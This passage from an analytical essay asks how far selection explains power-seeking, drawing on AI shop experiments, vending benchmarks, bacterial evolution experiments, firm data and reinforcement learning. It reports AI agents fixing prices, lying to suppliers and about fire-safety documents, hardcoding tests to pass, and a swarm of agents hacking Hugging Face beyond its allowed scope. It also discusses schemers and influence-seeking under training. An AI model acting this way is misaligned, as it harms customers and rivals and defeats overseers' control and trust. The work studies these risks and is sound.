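Claudius received the feedback a shopkeeper needs but failed to learn from it. Its promise to deliver products in person, wearing a blazer, suggests how imitation can go wrong, since a human shopkeeper might well have made the same promise.

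Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) describes a much better business. Anthropic switched to newer Claude models and gave Claudius customer records, a web browser and constant access to what each item had cost. Weekly losses largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had not trained any model to run a shop, so this is evidence that general training and good tools can produce an effective trader without selection among traders.

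One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. Anthropic commented that it had rediscovered why bureaucracy matters, because procedures preserve what an institution has learned from past mistakes. Claudius inherited a useful human habit here, but only because people picked it out and wrote it into its instructions.

An AI manager that Anthropic named Seymour Cash showed what happens without selection. Cash told Claudius to "Execute with discipline. Build the empire." Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. On some nights the two agents congratulated each other until morning, and one message credited the business with $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Neither agent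 corrected the other, and because both ran on the same underlying model, they shared many blind spots. The business needed stricter outside control, which staff eventually supplied by rewriting the prompts.

The shop was still easy to cheat. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, when Wall Street Journal reporters took over a version of the experiment with $1,000, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

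Simulated profits have since grown quickly. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its location and has one year to increase its bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge it, deliver late or go out of business. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000 over five runs. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, ranks first with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs says the best models keep using their tools steadily all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. The top models no longer show the decay seen in the runs of early 2025.

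Some of the models also cheated. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel there. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a better-behaved successor, but the company's later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the old tactics had returned in Claude Fable 5. This table shows the models' conduct alongside their balances in the version without competitors.

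| Model | Average balance after a year | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices; steered rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deception and power-seeking |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deception |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Outside the top ten, so under $7,343 | Fewer cartels than earlier Claude models; no deception found |
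| Claude Fable 5 | Outside the top ten, so under $7,343 | Lied to a supplier; planned to make a rival dependent on it; formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |

The table shows no consistent link between cheating and profit. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and also did poorly. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a digest of the company's posts, presents the Arena contest between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 as evidence that misconduct does not improve results. The samples are small, and the data on cheating and balances mostly come from different games.

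The instructions for the Arena say that after a year only the most profitable agents will continue and the others will be shut down, according to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing. The agents had therefore read about this selection, but none had been through it. Under these rules, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "substantially more aggressive" than two earlier Claude models. An agent could respond this way because it had worked out what it must do to survive, or because it was imitating the ruthless businessmen in novels. We can't tell which from the final balance. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger vending simulation, makes the general point that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

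Real shops remain much harder for AI agents to run than simulated ones. In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which runs on a Claude model, $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month on a three-year lease, so the money would cover about thirteen months of rent if Luna spent it on nothing else. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), citing a local news site, reports that by September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Andon Labs (2025) had already found deliberate deception and extreme flattery outside simulations, in the models running its real vending machines, including one that lied about fire-safety documents.

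None of these agents built up lasting power, and even an excellent AI trader could still own nothing under the same arrangements. Each run of Vending-Bench 2 starts with $500 and lasts a year, and no profits carry over to the next run. The simulated agents cannot use their profits to buy a second machine, so even GPT-6 Astra made only about $41 a day. In the real shops, people signed the leases, owned the accounts and stocked the shelves. Claudius had to ask a human before every purchase, and Anthropic says its agents still needed a great deal of human support.

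### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and took access that nobody had given them. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

No line of agents had outlasted its rivals by breaking into companies. The wide participation also suggests a cause other than selection. If more than half the agents took part within a few days, the behaviour was either common among them from the start or spread through their messages, and neither requires successful agents to leave more copies than unsuccessful ones. Their training had certainly favoured some habits over others, but whether that counts as selection is a separate question.

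METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to understand how the test was scored. This fits instrumental convergence well, because a narrow aim led them to seek access that it did not obviously require. But the test was a hacking test, and agents told to break into computers would need to make only a small mistake about which computers were in bounds to do what these ones did. A habit of trying every possible way in would explain much of their behavior without any long chain of reasoning. The incident is strong evidence that agents can be effective in ways nobody intended, but much weaker evidence about which of the three routes made them so.

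The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on the 20th that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. The agents had no lasting power, because their position depended on going unnoticed and on models that OpenAI could stop running.

The delay is less comforting, because OpenAI discovered that its own agents were the likely culprits only a week after the attack ended. The outer check worked, but slowly and after the damage. A developer also cannot assume that the habit has gone just because later tests don't show it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), revised in September to explain how one of its tests relates to the incident, cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

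Bacteria, retail chains and states have kept their gains for a long time while competitors tried to take them, which neither the shopkeepers nor the hackers managed. Planning, learning and imitation could in principle let an AI system do the same. Evidence from the history of organisms and firms is needed to tell whether the older cases did so mainly through selection or through their own planning and learning.

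## How much selection explains in organisms and in firms

The objection's first premise is that heuristic bundles gain power in nature and in markets mainly because failing bundles disappear. Biologists can test the claim about nature by starting with identical bacteria, letting selection act on some populations while nearly eliminating it in others, and comparing the descendants thousands of generations later. Economists can't run an economy twice, so they have to infer the strength of selection from records of which firms grew, shrank or closed.

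### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day researchers move 0.1 millilitres from each flask into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium, which contains a little glucose that limits the bacteria's growth. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. According to *The stagnation paradox*, the populations had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic forced the laboratory to freeze them.

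The researchers freeze a sample of each population every 500 generations. Freezing does the bacteria no lasting harm, so the researchers can revive old strains and make descendants compete against their ancestors. They mix the two strains in one flask and count each before and after the mixture grows, telling them apart by a harmless genetic marker that makes one strain's colonies red and the other's white. Fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates, so a strain with a fitness of 1.5 doubles three times while its competitor doubles twice.

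Earlier measurements had suggested that the average fitness $w$ after $t$ generations follows the curve

$$w = (1 + 0.00515\,t)^{0.095}$$

By this formula, the bacteria were 26% fitter than their ancestor after 2,000 generations, 55% fitter after 20,000 and 72% fitter after 60,000. The gains shrink over time but never stop. A rival curve with a ceiling at 70% fitted the early data nearly as well. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) ran more than 1,100 new competitions to test the two curves, using the nine of the twelve populations that still suited the standard test. All nine improved between generations 40,000 and 60,000, by 5.1% on average. The formula had predicted 3.9% and the rival curve 1.3%.

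Nobody taught these bacteria, and they could not work out what would help. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and most of those that affect fitness are harmful. The transmission term in the Price equation is therefore slightly negative. Selection accounts for slightly more than the whole gain in fitness, so the word "mainly" in the premise is too weak for bacteria in a flask.

The word "disappear" fits less well, because the daily transfer discards 99% of the cells at random, without favoring better types. Those types spread because they multiply faster between transfers, so the experiment is mostly evidence for the power of differential copying.

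The result also depends on which traits selection favours in the flask. *The stagnation paradox* points out that fitness here means success against competitors, and that evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone. The bacteria became better at getting the glucose before their neighbours did, and a population can improve at that for decades without being able to produce more in total.

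### The same species with selection almost switched off

In a mutation-accumulation experiment, the researcher grows colonies from single cells on a plate, picks one colony at random, spreads its cells on a new plate and repeats the process. Each line passes through one cell at every transfer, and that cell's chance of founding the next colony depends very little on its quality. Travis Kibota and Michael Lynch carried 50 lines of *E. coli* through 300 transfers in this way.

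*Spontaneous Deleterious Mutation* (Lynch, Blanchard and colleagues, 1999) reports that after about 7,000 cell divisions the lines carried roughly one harmful mutation each. The average mutation slowed growth by about 1.2%, an estimate that the method biases upwards, so the loss was between 1% and 2%. On Lenski's curve, bacteria under selection gain about 41% over the same number of generations. The comparison is rough, since one experiment measured growth and the other measured success against a competitor, but the difference is large enough to hold despite this.

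I put at least as much weight on how small the loss is. If decline continued at 1.5% per 7,000 divisions, it would take well over 100,000 divisions to undo a 41% gain. Without selection, improvement stops almost at once, but earlier gains wear away very slowly. For AI, the absence of selection is a reason to doubt that a system will acquire good habits from scratch, but it gives little reason to expect a system to lose good habits it already has, particularly if people can copy it without errors.

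Selection is also hard to switch off completely. In *Selection in a growing colony biases results of mutation accumulation experiments*, Mahilkar, Raj and colleagues (2022) took 22 lines of *E. coli* through 80 transfers. Average growth fell, as in earlier work, but ten lines were growing faster than the ancestor after 40 transfers, and seven still were after 80. They attribute the faster growth to selection inside the colony, which goes through some 25 generations before anyone picks a cell from it. A mutant that appears early and divides faster fills more of the colony, so a random pick is more likely to land on it. In their simulations, this selection made helpful mutations look more common than they were.

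Passing each line of bacteria through a single colony every day was meant to minimise selection, but it failed to do so with the pneumonia bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. *Frequent Beneficial Mutations during Single-Colony Serial Transfer of Streptococcus pneumoniae* reports that average fitness rose anyway. The procedure had selected for survival in an old, crowded colony, a trait the experimenters had not considered. In one line, a mutation that helped on the plate was accompanied by much slower growth in liquid.

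### Abilities that nothing tests

Glucose is the only food that Lenski's bacteria were meant to use, so their ability to use other foods has not affected their success. In *The Origins of Specialization*, Cooper (2014) recalls wondering aloud as a graduate student whether the populations had become specialists. A colleague answered that of course they had, because the experiment had selected for streamlined bacteria that had lost unused functions.

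This could happen in two ways. A mutation that speeds up growth on glucose might impair growth on something else, so that selection itself causes the loss. Or mutations that damage an unused ability might accumulate because selection doesn't remove them. In 2000, Cooper and Lenski measured the populations' respiration on 95 carbon sources after up to 20,000 generations. Many of the same abilities had declined in population after population. Random damage shouldn't affect the same abilities so often, so they concluded that selection was mostly responsible.

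Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the respiration test and got a similar pattern. But the test also showed a decline on glucose, where everyone knew that the bacteria had improved enormously. So they measured growth directly instead, mostly on foods for which the earlier study had found losses. By then about half the populations had become "mutators", whose faulty DNA repair raises the mutation rate roughly a hundredfold. The table counts combinations of strain and food. (The figures for normal strains at 20,000 generations and for mutators at 50,000 come from subtraction.)

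| Strains | Growing faster than the ancestor | Growing slower |
|---|---|---|
| All, 20,000 generations | 165 | 99 |
| Mutators | 47 | 41 |
| Normal mutation rate | 118 | 58 |
| All, 50,000 generations | 119 | 167 |
| Mutators | 39 | 115 |
| Normal mutation rate | 80 | 52 |

After 20,000 generations the bacteria had, on balance, become better at using foods they had never encountered. Most of the later decay was in the mutators, as expected if accumulated damage was the cause. Cooling the bacteria from 37°C to 30°C restored 35 of the 61 abilities that mutators had lost altogether, but only 6 of 23 in the other strains, which fits the idea that the mutators had accumulated slightly unstable proteins. Cooper, whose earlier conclusion was in question, accepted the correction and attributed these losses to mutation in the absence of selection.

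Resistance to antibiotics declined too. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* tested 15 antibiotics on lines of bacteria that had evolved for up to 50,000 generations without exposure to any. Increases in sensitivity outnumbered increases in resistance by ten to one.

In these experiments, selection builds abilities that the environment rewards and maintains them against damage. An ability needs more maintenance when copying is less accurate. Lines with normal copying kept most of their unused abilities for 50,000 generations, while the mutators were losing theirs.

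### Routines as heredity

Firms have no DNA, so anyone who claims that markets select among them has to say what a surviving firm passes on. The fullest answer came from the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who proposed in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that a firm's routines play the part of genes. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as setting prices, hiring people, checking quality or deciding when to invest. Nobody needs to know the whole routine, because each employee knows how to respond to what the others do, and the firm preserves the routine by carrying it out.

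Selection in Nelson and Winter's theory works mainly through growth. A firm with profitable routines expands, so those routines govern a larger part of the industry, even if no firm closes or has offspring. Firms also have routines for changing their routines. A firm with satisfactory profits carries on as before, while one that does badly searches for better routines by experimenting or copying a competitor. Nelson and Winter openly called their theory Lamarckian for this reason.

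The theory describes the retail chain discussed earlier rather well. When the chain opens a new branch, it copies the layout, markup and way of promoting managers from existing branches. It can do this quite faithfully because head office has the manuals and can send experienced staff, while a rival trying to imitate it sees only the shop floor. But firms' routines for search already make them very different from bacteria, whose mutations don't become more useful when food is short.

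In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that selection favours inert organisations, which would make firms more like bacteria. An organisation is inert, in their sense, if it reorganises much more slowly than its surroundings change. Customers, investors and courts, they argued, prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did, which requires a structure that stays much the same from day to day. Whatever makes a structure easy to reproduce also makes it hard to change. They expected attempts to change core features, such as an organisation's mission or form of authority, to raise the risk of failure, because a reorganised firm loses some of the reliability it had built up and is in some ways a new firm again.

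If Hannan and Freeman are right, industries change mostly because new organisations replace old ones, as in the example of the thousand firms, none of which ever changed its rule. The premise depends on something like this being true. But their claim holds best for core features, such as a chain's mission. They accepted that organisations change peripheral features, such as a chain's markup, much more easily.

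### Old doubts about the analogy

The economist Edith Penrose attacked biological analogies for firms in 1952, two years after Alchian had explained order in markets by the survival of lucky firms. Animals compete because they produce more young than the available food can support. Firms don't breed, and they compete only because people start businesses to make profits. Penrose therefore argued that without human motives there would be no competition to select among firms. She also thought the analogy hid the most important fact about firms, which is that the people running them make decisions and can try to change the conditions they face.

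Winter raised a different difficulty in 1964, long before his book with Nelson. Market selection can leave only firms that behave as if they maximised profit, as mainstream economists assumed, only if success has lasting causes. Suppose a firm happens to choose the right price this year, earns a lot and doubles in size. If it chooses next year's price by tossing a coin, its growth has not made it any more likely to choose well again. Selection can shape behaviour only to the extent that firms behave consistently and profits turn into growth. In the later book, routines supply that consistency.

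Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* puts the doubt about heredity in quantitative terms. Companies sometimes spin off others, but much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, who can't be copied into the new company. If a company's great-great-grandchildren no longer resemble it, then selection from more than four generations back has no remaining effect.

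A small calculation shows what weak heredity does. Let each round of selection raise the average of some trait by $s$, and let successors keep a fraction $r$ of the lead that the survivors have over an unselected newcomer. The lead then settles at

$$\frac{r\,s}{1-r}$$

If successors keep half of what distinguishes their parents, the lead never exceeds the gain from one round of selection. If they keep 90%, the lead reaches nine rounds' worth, and if they keep 99%, it reaches ninety-nine. *E. coli* is at the high end of this scale, since by Cooper's figure a cell acquires a new mutation only about once in a thousand divisions. Nobody has a comparable figure for firms, but spin-offs that keep 99% of a parent's distinctive habits must be rare.

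Yudkowsky also estimates, in bits, how much of the information in a company's design comes from selection and how much comes from people. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. If half of all new companies fail within five years, surviving that long adds at most one bit. Surviving ten such periods adds at most ten bits, enough to pick one design out of 1,024. People supply designs that take hundreds or thousands of bits to specify, so bankruptcy contributes only the last few bits.

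I find this convincing for complicated features but less so for firms as a whole, because one round of sorting can be enough to spread a simple trait, as with the self-copying robots that lack an off switch. The reader who imagined those robots also mentions economist Robin Hanson's idea of space colonisers that use up common resources as they go. Such colonisers might be very rare at first and still eventually dominate the frontier, without becoming more complex.

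Something similar can happen in a market without any heredity between firms. Suppose firms with an aggressive rule, such as putting every spare dollar into new branches, hold 1% of an industry and grow 30% a year while the rest grow 5%. The aggressive firms will have half the industry in about 22 years, even if no company dies or leaves offspring. They only have to keep their rule, and Hannan and Freeman give some reason to think they might.

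Other readers of the essay argued over whether ideas, rather than companies, evolve. One wrote that a successful idea is likely to spread to other corporations without anything like reproduction. Another replied that W. Edwards Deming and others tried to bring statistical quality control into American factories from the 1930s to the mid-1980s, yet few companies had adopted it even after the government created an award for quality in 1987. A third cited Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, in which the unit of selection is the business plan, and met the objection that people copy plans too loosely for selection to build on. The exchange doesn't settle the question, but Deming's experience suggests that firms imitate one another slowly and unevenly, even when a practice has been shown to work.

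### What the records of firms show

Economists can put a number on some of this. An industry's productivity can rise because firms improve or because business moves from worse firms to better ones. Take an industry with two firms of equal size. One produces 120 units per worker and the other 80, an average of 100. A few years later the first produces 126 and has 55% of the workers, and the second produces 84 and has 45%. The average is now 107.1. If only the shares had changed, it would be 102, so reallocation accounts for 2 points of the rise and improvement inside the firms for the other 5.1. These are the two terms of the Price equation, with a firm's share of the workforce in place of its number of offspring. (Published studies divide the change in slightly different ways and treat firms that enter or close separately.)

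In 2015, Giovanni Dosi and three colleagues applied this kind of analysis to manufacturing firms in the United States and several European countries. Change within firms contributed more to productivity growth than reallocation between them. More productive firms should grow faster if markets reward efficiency, but the link between productivity and growth was weak. A firm's growth was more closely related to recent changes in its productivity than to how productive it was compared with its rivals. Selection therefore explained much less in these firms than in Lenski's flasks, where it accounts for everything.

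Markets may also select for something other than efficiency. Most records give a plant's sales in money, not in tons or gallons, so a plant that charges high prices looks productive. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson avoided this problem in 2008 by studying American plants that made nearly uniform goods, such as ready-mixed concrete, bread and block ice, for which the census had recorded physical quantities. This let them separate how much a plant produced from what it charged.

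In an invented example, one bakery bakes 100 loaves per worker and sells them at $3, while another bakes 90 and sells them at $3.50 because it is next to a school. The first is more efficient, but the second takes in $315 per worker against $300 and is more likely to survive a bad year. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson found that efficient plants did survive more often, but that differences in demand mattered more. They also found that new plants tended to charge less than established ones, so studies based on sales had underestimated the new plants' efficiency.

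The market selects for profitability, and efficiency is only one source of profit. Surviving firms therefore don't necessarily have rules that produce more with less. This may not matter much for the question of power, since a firm with loyal customers and high prices has more power over its market than a firm that only makes concrete efficiently.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan reported in 2006 that nearly all the growth in labour productivity in American retailing during the 1990s came from productive new shops replacing unproductive ones that closed. Shops that stayed open contributed very little. This looks like strong selection, but many of the new shops belonged to large national chains, and much of the reallocation took place between shops of the same company. When head office closes a poor branch and opens a better one elsewhere, it decides which shops to keep and copy. This is breeder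 selection, with the firm as the breeder, and the results owe as much to the firm's planning as to the market. Even the small independent shops that closed lost to competitors that people had designed.

The strength of selection among firms isn't constant either. Ryan Decker, Haltiwanger and two colleagues found in 2020 that, since the 1980s, productive American businesses had come to expand less relative to unproductive ones. Selection on productivity was weakening in the same decades that some American companies became extraordinarily large.

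### How much of the premise survives

The premise holds for organisms if selection includes copying as well as removal. The experiments make like-for-like comparisons, and the gain with selection is many times larger than any change without it.

Selection explains the traits of firms only partly, at best. Markets remove bad firms and let good ones grow, and when a simple rule leads to fast growth, this can reshape an industry. But in the best-measured cases, improvement within firms contributes more to productivity growth than reallocation between them, firms survive and grow because of high demand as well as efficiency, and some of what looks like selection among shops is planning by the companies that own them. These measurements are also biased toward productivity, because that is what the records contain. Nobody has measured selection on habits such as haggling or lobbying, where it might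 be stronger or weaker.

This weakens the objection, because firms became powerful under selection that was weak, inconsistent and often favored something other than good rules. If weak selection did not keep firms harmless, it gives little assurance that AI will be harmless.

The comparison of AI systems to firms is also weaker if firms owe much of their success to managers who learn, imitate and plan, because firms are then poor examples of habits gaining power without a plan. Bacteria have no plan but have been under selection for billions of years, while a company faces much weaker selection but has thousands of people planning what it does next. Neither is a precedent for a system that becomes powerful without a plan or selection.

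Today's AI systems may not fit that description either, because they are trained before anyone uses them. How far they resemble bacteria or firms depends largely on whether training is more like the daily transfer of bacteria in Lenski's laboratory or a manager changing a price after a bad week.

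## Whether training and retraining amount to selection

An AI model goes through four processes that people compare to selection. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters of a single network. The developer trains several networks, or saves several snapshots (checkpoints) of one network, and keeps whichever does best. After release, the developer may retrain the model on records of its use. Eventually the developer builds a successor, partly from the old model's output.

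Whether any of these counts as selection depends on what varies, what successors inherit, what the process removes and which standard decides.

| Process | What varies | What successors inherit | What the process removes | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient updates | Habits inside one network | Almost every parameter, nearly unchanged, from step to step | No network; some habits become rarer | The training score |
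| Choice among runs and checkpoints | Whole networks and the settings behind them | Exact copies of the winner | The losing networks | Benchmarks that the developer picks |
| Retraining on records of use | Recorded behaviour | Whatever the new training reproduces | Records that the developer leaves out | The rule for keeping records |
| Succession | Models, methods and data sets | Data and methods, sometimes parameters | The old model, once the developer retires it | The developer's judgement and the market |

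Choosing among training runs and checkpoints most closely resembles the market's removal of firms, but it usually happens only a few times per model. Picking the best of 32 checkpoints supplies at most five bits of information, counted as Yudkowsky did for companies. Gradient updates happen far more often and adjust billions of parameters, so they are the most likely source of effective habits.

### How an update changes a habit

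The resemblance to selection is clearest in reinforcement learning. Suppose a coding agent is working on a program that fails its tests. It can repair the program honestly, or it can write the expected answers straight into the code, which programmers call hardcoding. A simple form of training then takes these steps:

1. The model gives each action a probability, say 70% for an honest repair and 30% for hardcoding, and draws one at random.
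2. A scoring program runs the tests and awards 1 point if they pass and 0 if they fail.
3. The training algorithm compares this score with the average for similar attempts.
4. For every parameter, the algorithm works out whether raising it slightly would make the chosen action more probable or less.
5. It moves every parameter by a tiny amount. After an above-average score the chosen action becomes more probable, and after a below-average score it becomes less probable.

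If 30% of attempts hardcode and pass 95% of the time, and the rest are honest repairs that pass 60% of the time, the average score is 0.705. Hardcoding's expected score is above that average and honest repair's is below it. Suppose each round of training raises the odds of hardcoding by a tenth. Its share then grows from 30% to 74% after twenty rounds and to 98% after fifty. Rule A spread along the same kind of curve among the firms whose newcomers copied survivors.

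The likeness goes deeper than the shape of the curve. Averaged over many attempts, the change in any one parameter $\theta$ is proportional to a covariance,

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(R,\ \frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

where $R$ is the score and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gave to the actions it took. The second quantity in the bracket measures how strongly a rise in $\theta$ favours those actions. Price's selection term, $\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)$, has the same form, with fitness where the score stands here. A habit gains ground to the extent that attempts containing it score better than attempts without it.

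A training update resembles the culling of habits, but it is selection only if we count habits as the individuals. There is one network before the update and one after it, so at the level of networks the whole change is transmission, as when a manager changes a price after a bad week.

Even for habits, the resemblance to selection is imperfect. A habit whose probability falls from 30% to 0.1% is still in the network, unlike a bacterium that has starved, and an unusual situation may bring it out again. Most of a language model's training also involves no trial and error. In pretraining, the algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next word in a text with the actual word, and adjusts every parameter to reduce the error. The model doesn't have to produce a good answer first, because the text already contains one.

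How credit reaches a single action also matters. Redwood Research gives the textbook rule, under which training strengthens an action at step $t$ in proportion to its return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the $r$ terms are the rewards at each step and $\gamma$ is a discount on later ones. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of a task. Without a discount, every action in the attempt then gets the same credit, as the moves in a won game of Pong did. Over many attempts a useless action's luck averages out, but a harmful action that tends to accompany success keeps gaining.

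### Habits that the score doesn't touch

Training would have different effects on an agent's habits of retrying when blocked, requesting more computing time and keeping spare copies. Retrying raises the pass rate, so it would become more common. Requesting computing time would also become more common if the training environment grants it without penalty. Keeping spare copies helps only if the environment sometimes loses files. If it never loses files and the developer subtracts a little reward for every extra step, the habit would fade.

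Training can remove habits that would help an agent gain resources, and it can also produce them. Which happens depends on what the training tasks reward, not on whether anyone wanted the habit. If a situation never comes up in training, the score doesn't directly measure what the agent would do in it. An agent that has never come across the password to a company's bank account has never been rewarded or penalised for using one, so its behaviour would depend on how its other habits carried over.

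The filter also depends on how well the score measures what developers want. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists things current systems do to score well on tasks, such as hardcoding test cases, training on the test set and downplaying problems in their work. Developers did not ask for these behaviors. They appear because they raise the score, much as the quail breeders got more deaths by choosing birds on individual weight.

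### Patterns that score well for the wrong reasons

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research turned this reasoning into the behavioural selection model, in which cognitive patterns inside one AI gain or lose influence. They drew a diagram of causes and effects that runs from a pattern's actions in training, through the reward, to the influence the pattern has when people use the AI. The model then asks which patterns act in training in ways that lead to their own selection. Mallen's later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three prominent answers:

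- Fitness-seekers aim at reward, or at influence in deployment, for its own sake.
- Schemers aim at influence in deployment because it would help them reach some long-term goal.
- Kludges aim at an assortment of narrower things that earned reward in training, such as hardcoded tests or flattery of the user.

A kludge is a bundle of heuristics that training has shaped. In their ideal forms, all three families behave alike in training, so the score doesn't distinguish them, but they would behave differently in deployment. Mallen compares this with people, whose ancestors all faced selection but who now differ in their appetite for status or risk and so lead very different lives.

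He expects a competent reward-seeker to look for new ways of getting what it wants as opportunities arise, and thinks a kludge is unlikely to carry out unprecedented strategies. If he's right, kludges, the family that most resembles bacteria, are the least worrying of the three. Bacteria can't devise unprecedented strategies either, but selection keeps adding habits to their lineages, whereas a kludge stops acquiring habits when training stops, unless one of the later processes continues to add them.

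Redwood Research also gives a reason to expect fewer schemers. A schemer needs the extra reasoning that it should pursue reward only while that serves its real goal, and this reasoning may atrophy if it never changes what the AI does in training. Leiby and Marx's bacteria suggest some caution, since lines that copied their DNA accurately kept most of their unused abilities for 50,000 generations. Unused reasoning in a network would need something to wear it away, such as weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step.

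Mallen acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection affects its motivations, and that this reflection might be the main cause of them. He also points out that much of human motivation comes from culture, and he expects something similar in AI systems once they can communicate, remember and learn reliably during use. At present, he says, they tend to break down during very long tasks.

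The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that some patterns tend to expand their own influence, and gave organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies as examples. In his account, machine learning searches through a huge number of policies and keeps those that score well. Once the search includes policies that understand the world, a policy that seeks influence will score well too, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Many different goals would lead to this behaviour, while the goal the developer intended is a narrow target.

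One objection is that training also penalises these patterns. An agent that spends part of its time collecting influence has less time for the task. If this lowers its pass rate from 60% to 58%, thousands of updates would push slightly against the pattern, and it would shrink. Christiano offers the related reassurance that training modifies successful policies gradually, so a network may already be doing roughly the right thing when influence-seeking would still be too crude to score well.

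He answers that this advantage may not last. If a more capable system understands its goal imperfectly, becoming slightly more influence-seeking could improve its score as much as understanding the goal slightly better. He called it very plausible that influence-seeking would emerge by default, but said he did not know how often training would run into it.

The objection is strong for crude habits. If an agent hoards computing time during training and loses points for it, updates will weaken the habit without any network having to fail. The objection is much weaker for a pattern that produces perfect behavior until deployment, because the pattern's only disadvantage in training is the extra reasoning involved. Christiano's argument therefore requires a system that understands its situation, and it gives little reason to think that a bundle of simple rules would seek power.

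Efforts to remove such patterns can backfire. Redwood Research warns that if developers notice a model tampering with its own reward and train against the signs they noticed, the next model's misbehaviour may be harder to notice. This is not especially hard to avoid in principle, but a developer in a race may have to choose between releasing a model that visibly misbehaves, training harder against the warning signs, and falling behind. Redwood Research also mentions the possibility that developers can arrange training so that well-behaved patterns score almost as well as any others.

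### What changes when whole learners compete

The selection described so far happens inside one network. Population-based training, which DeepMind used for its capture-the-flag agents, adds competition among networks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports an experiment that shows how much difference this competition can make. The paper examines systems that improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender that has to predict clicks can become more accurate by learning its readers' tastes or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

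Making the learner short-sighted looks like a simple precaution, since a system that counts only immediate reward has no reason to invest in its future inputs. To test this, the researchers had each learner play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

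Defecting always gives a learner half a point more in the current round and takes away a whole point in the next. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 every round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learners to count only the current round, so the intended behaviour was to defect. A learner that cooperated was giving up present reward to improve its own future reward, which this setting should have prevented.

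With ordinary training, the learners almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop that periodically ranked the learners by their latest reward, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly altered settings such as how fast each learner adjusted. The rewards stayed the same, and each learner still optimized only its reward in the current round, but in large populations the learners often ended up cooperating.

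For example, suppose four learners out of twenty happen to cooperate every round while sixteen defect. At the end of a ten-round interval, the cooperators have just received 0 and the defectors −1/2, so the outer loop copies the four cooperators over four of the defectors. Unless the inner loop pulls some cooperators back to defecting, their number grows by four each interval, and all twenty learners cooperate after four intervals. The population therefore behaves as if it looked ahead, even though no individual learner does.

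The effect grew with the size of the population and with how often the outer loop intervened. It appeared even when the outer loop did so after every round, and the researchers thought a second mechanism was at work. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time, so its current reward tends to be higher, and the outer loop responds to this correlation. They tested this without an outer loop, using Q-learning, which learns a value for each action. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. Selection among networks is therefore sufficient to produce the far-sighted behaviour but not necessary.

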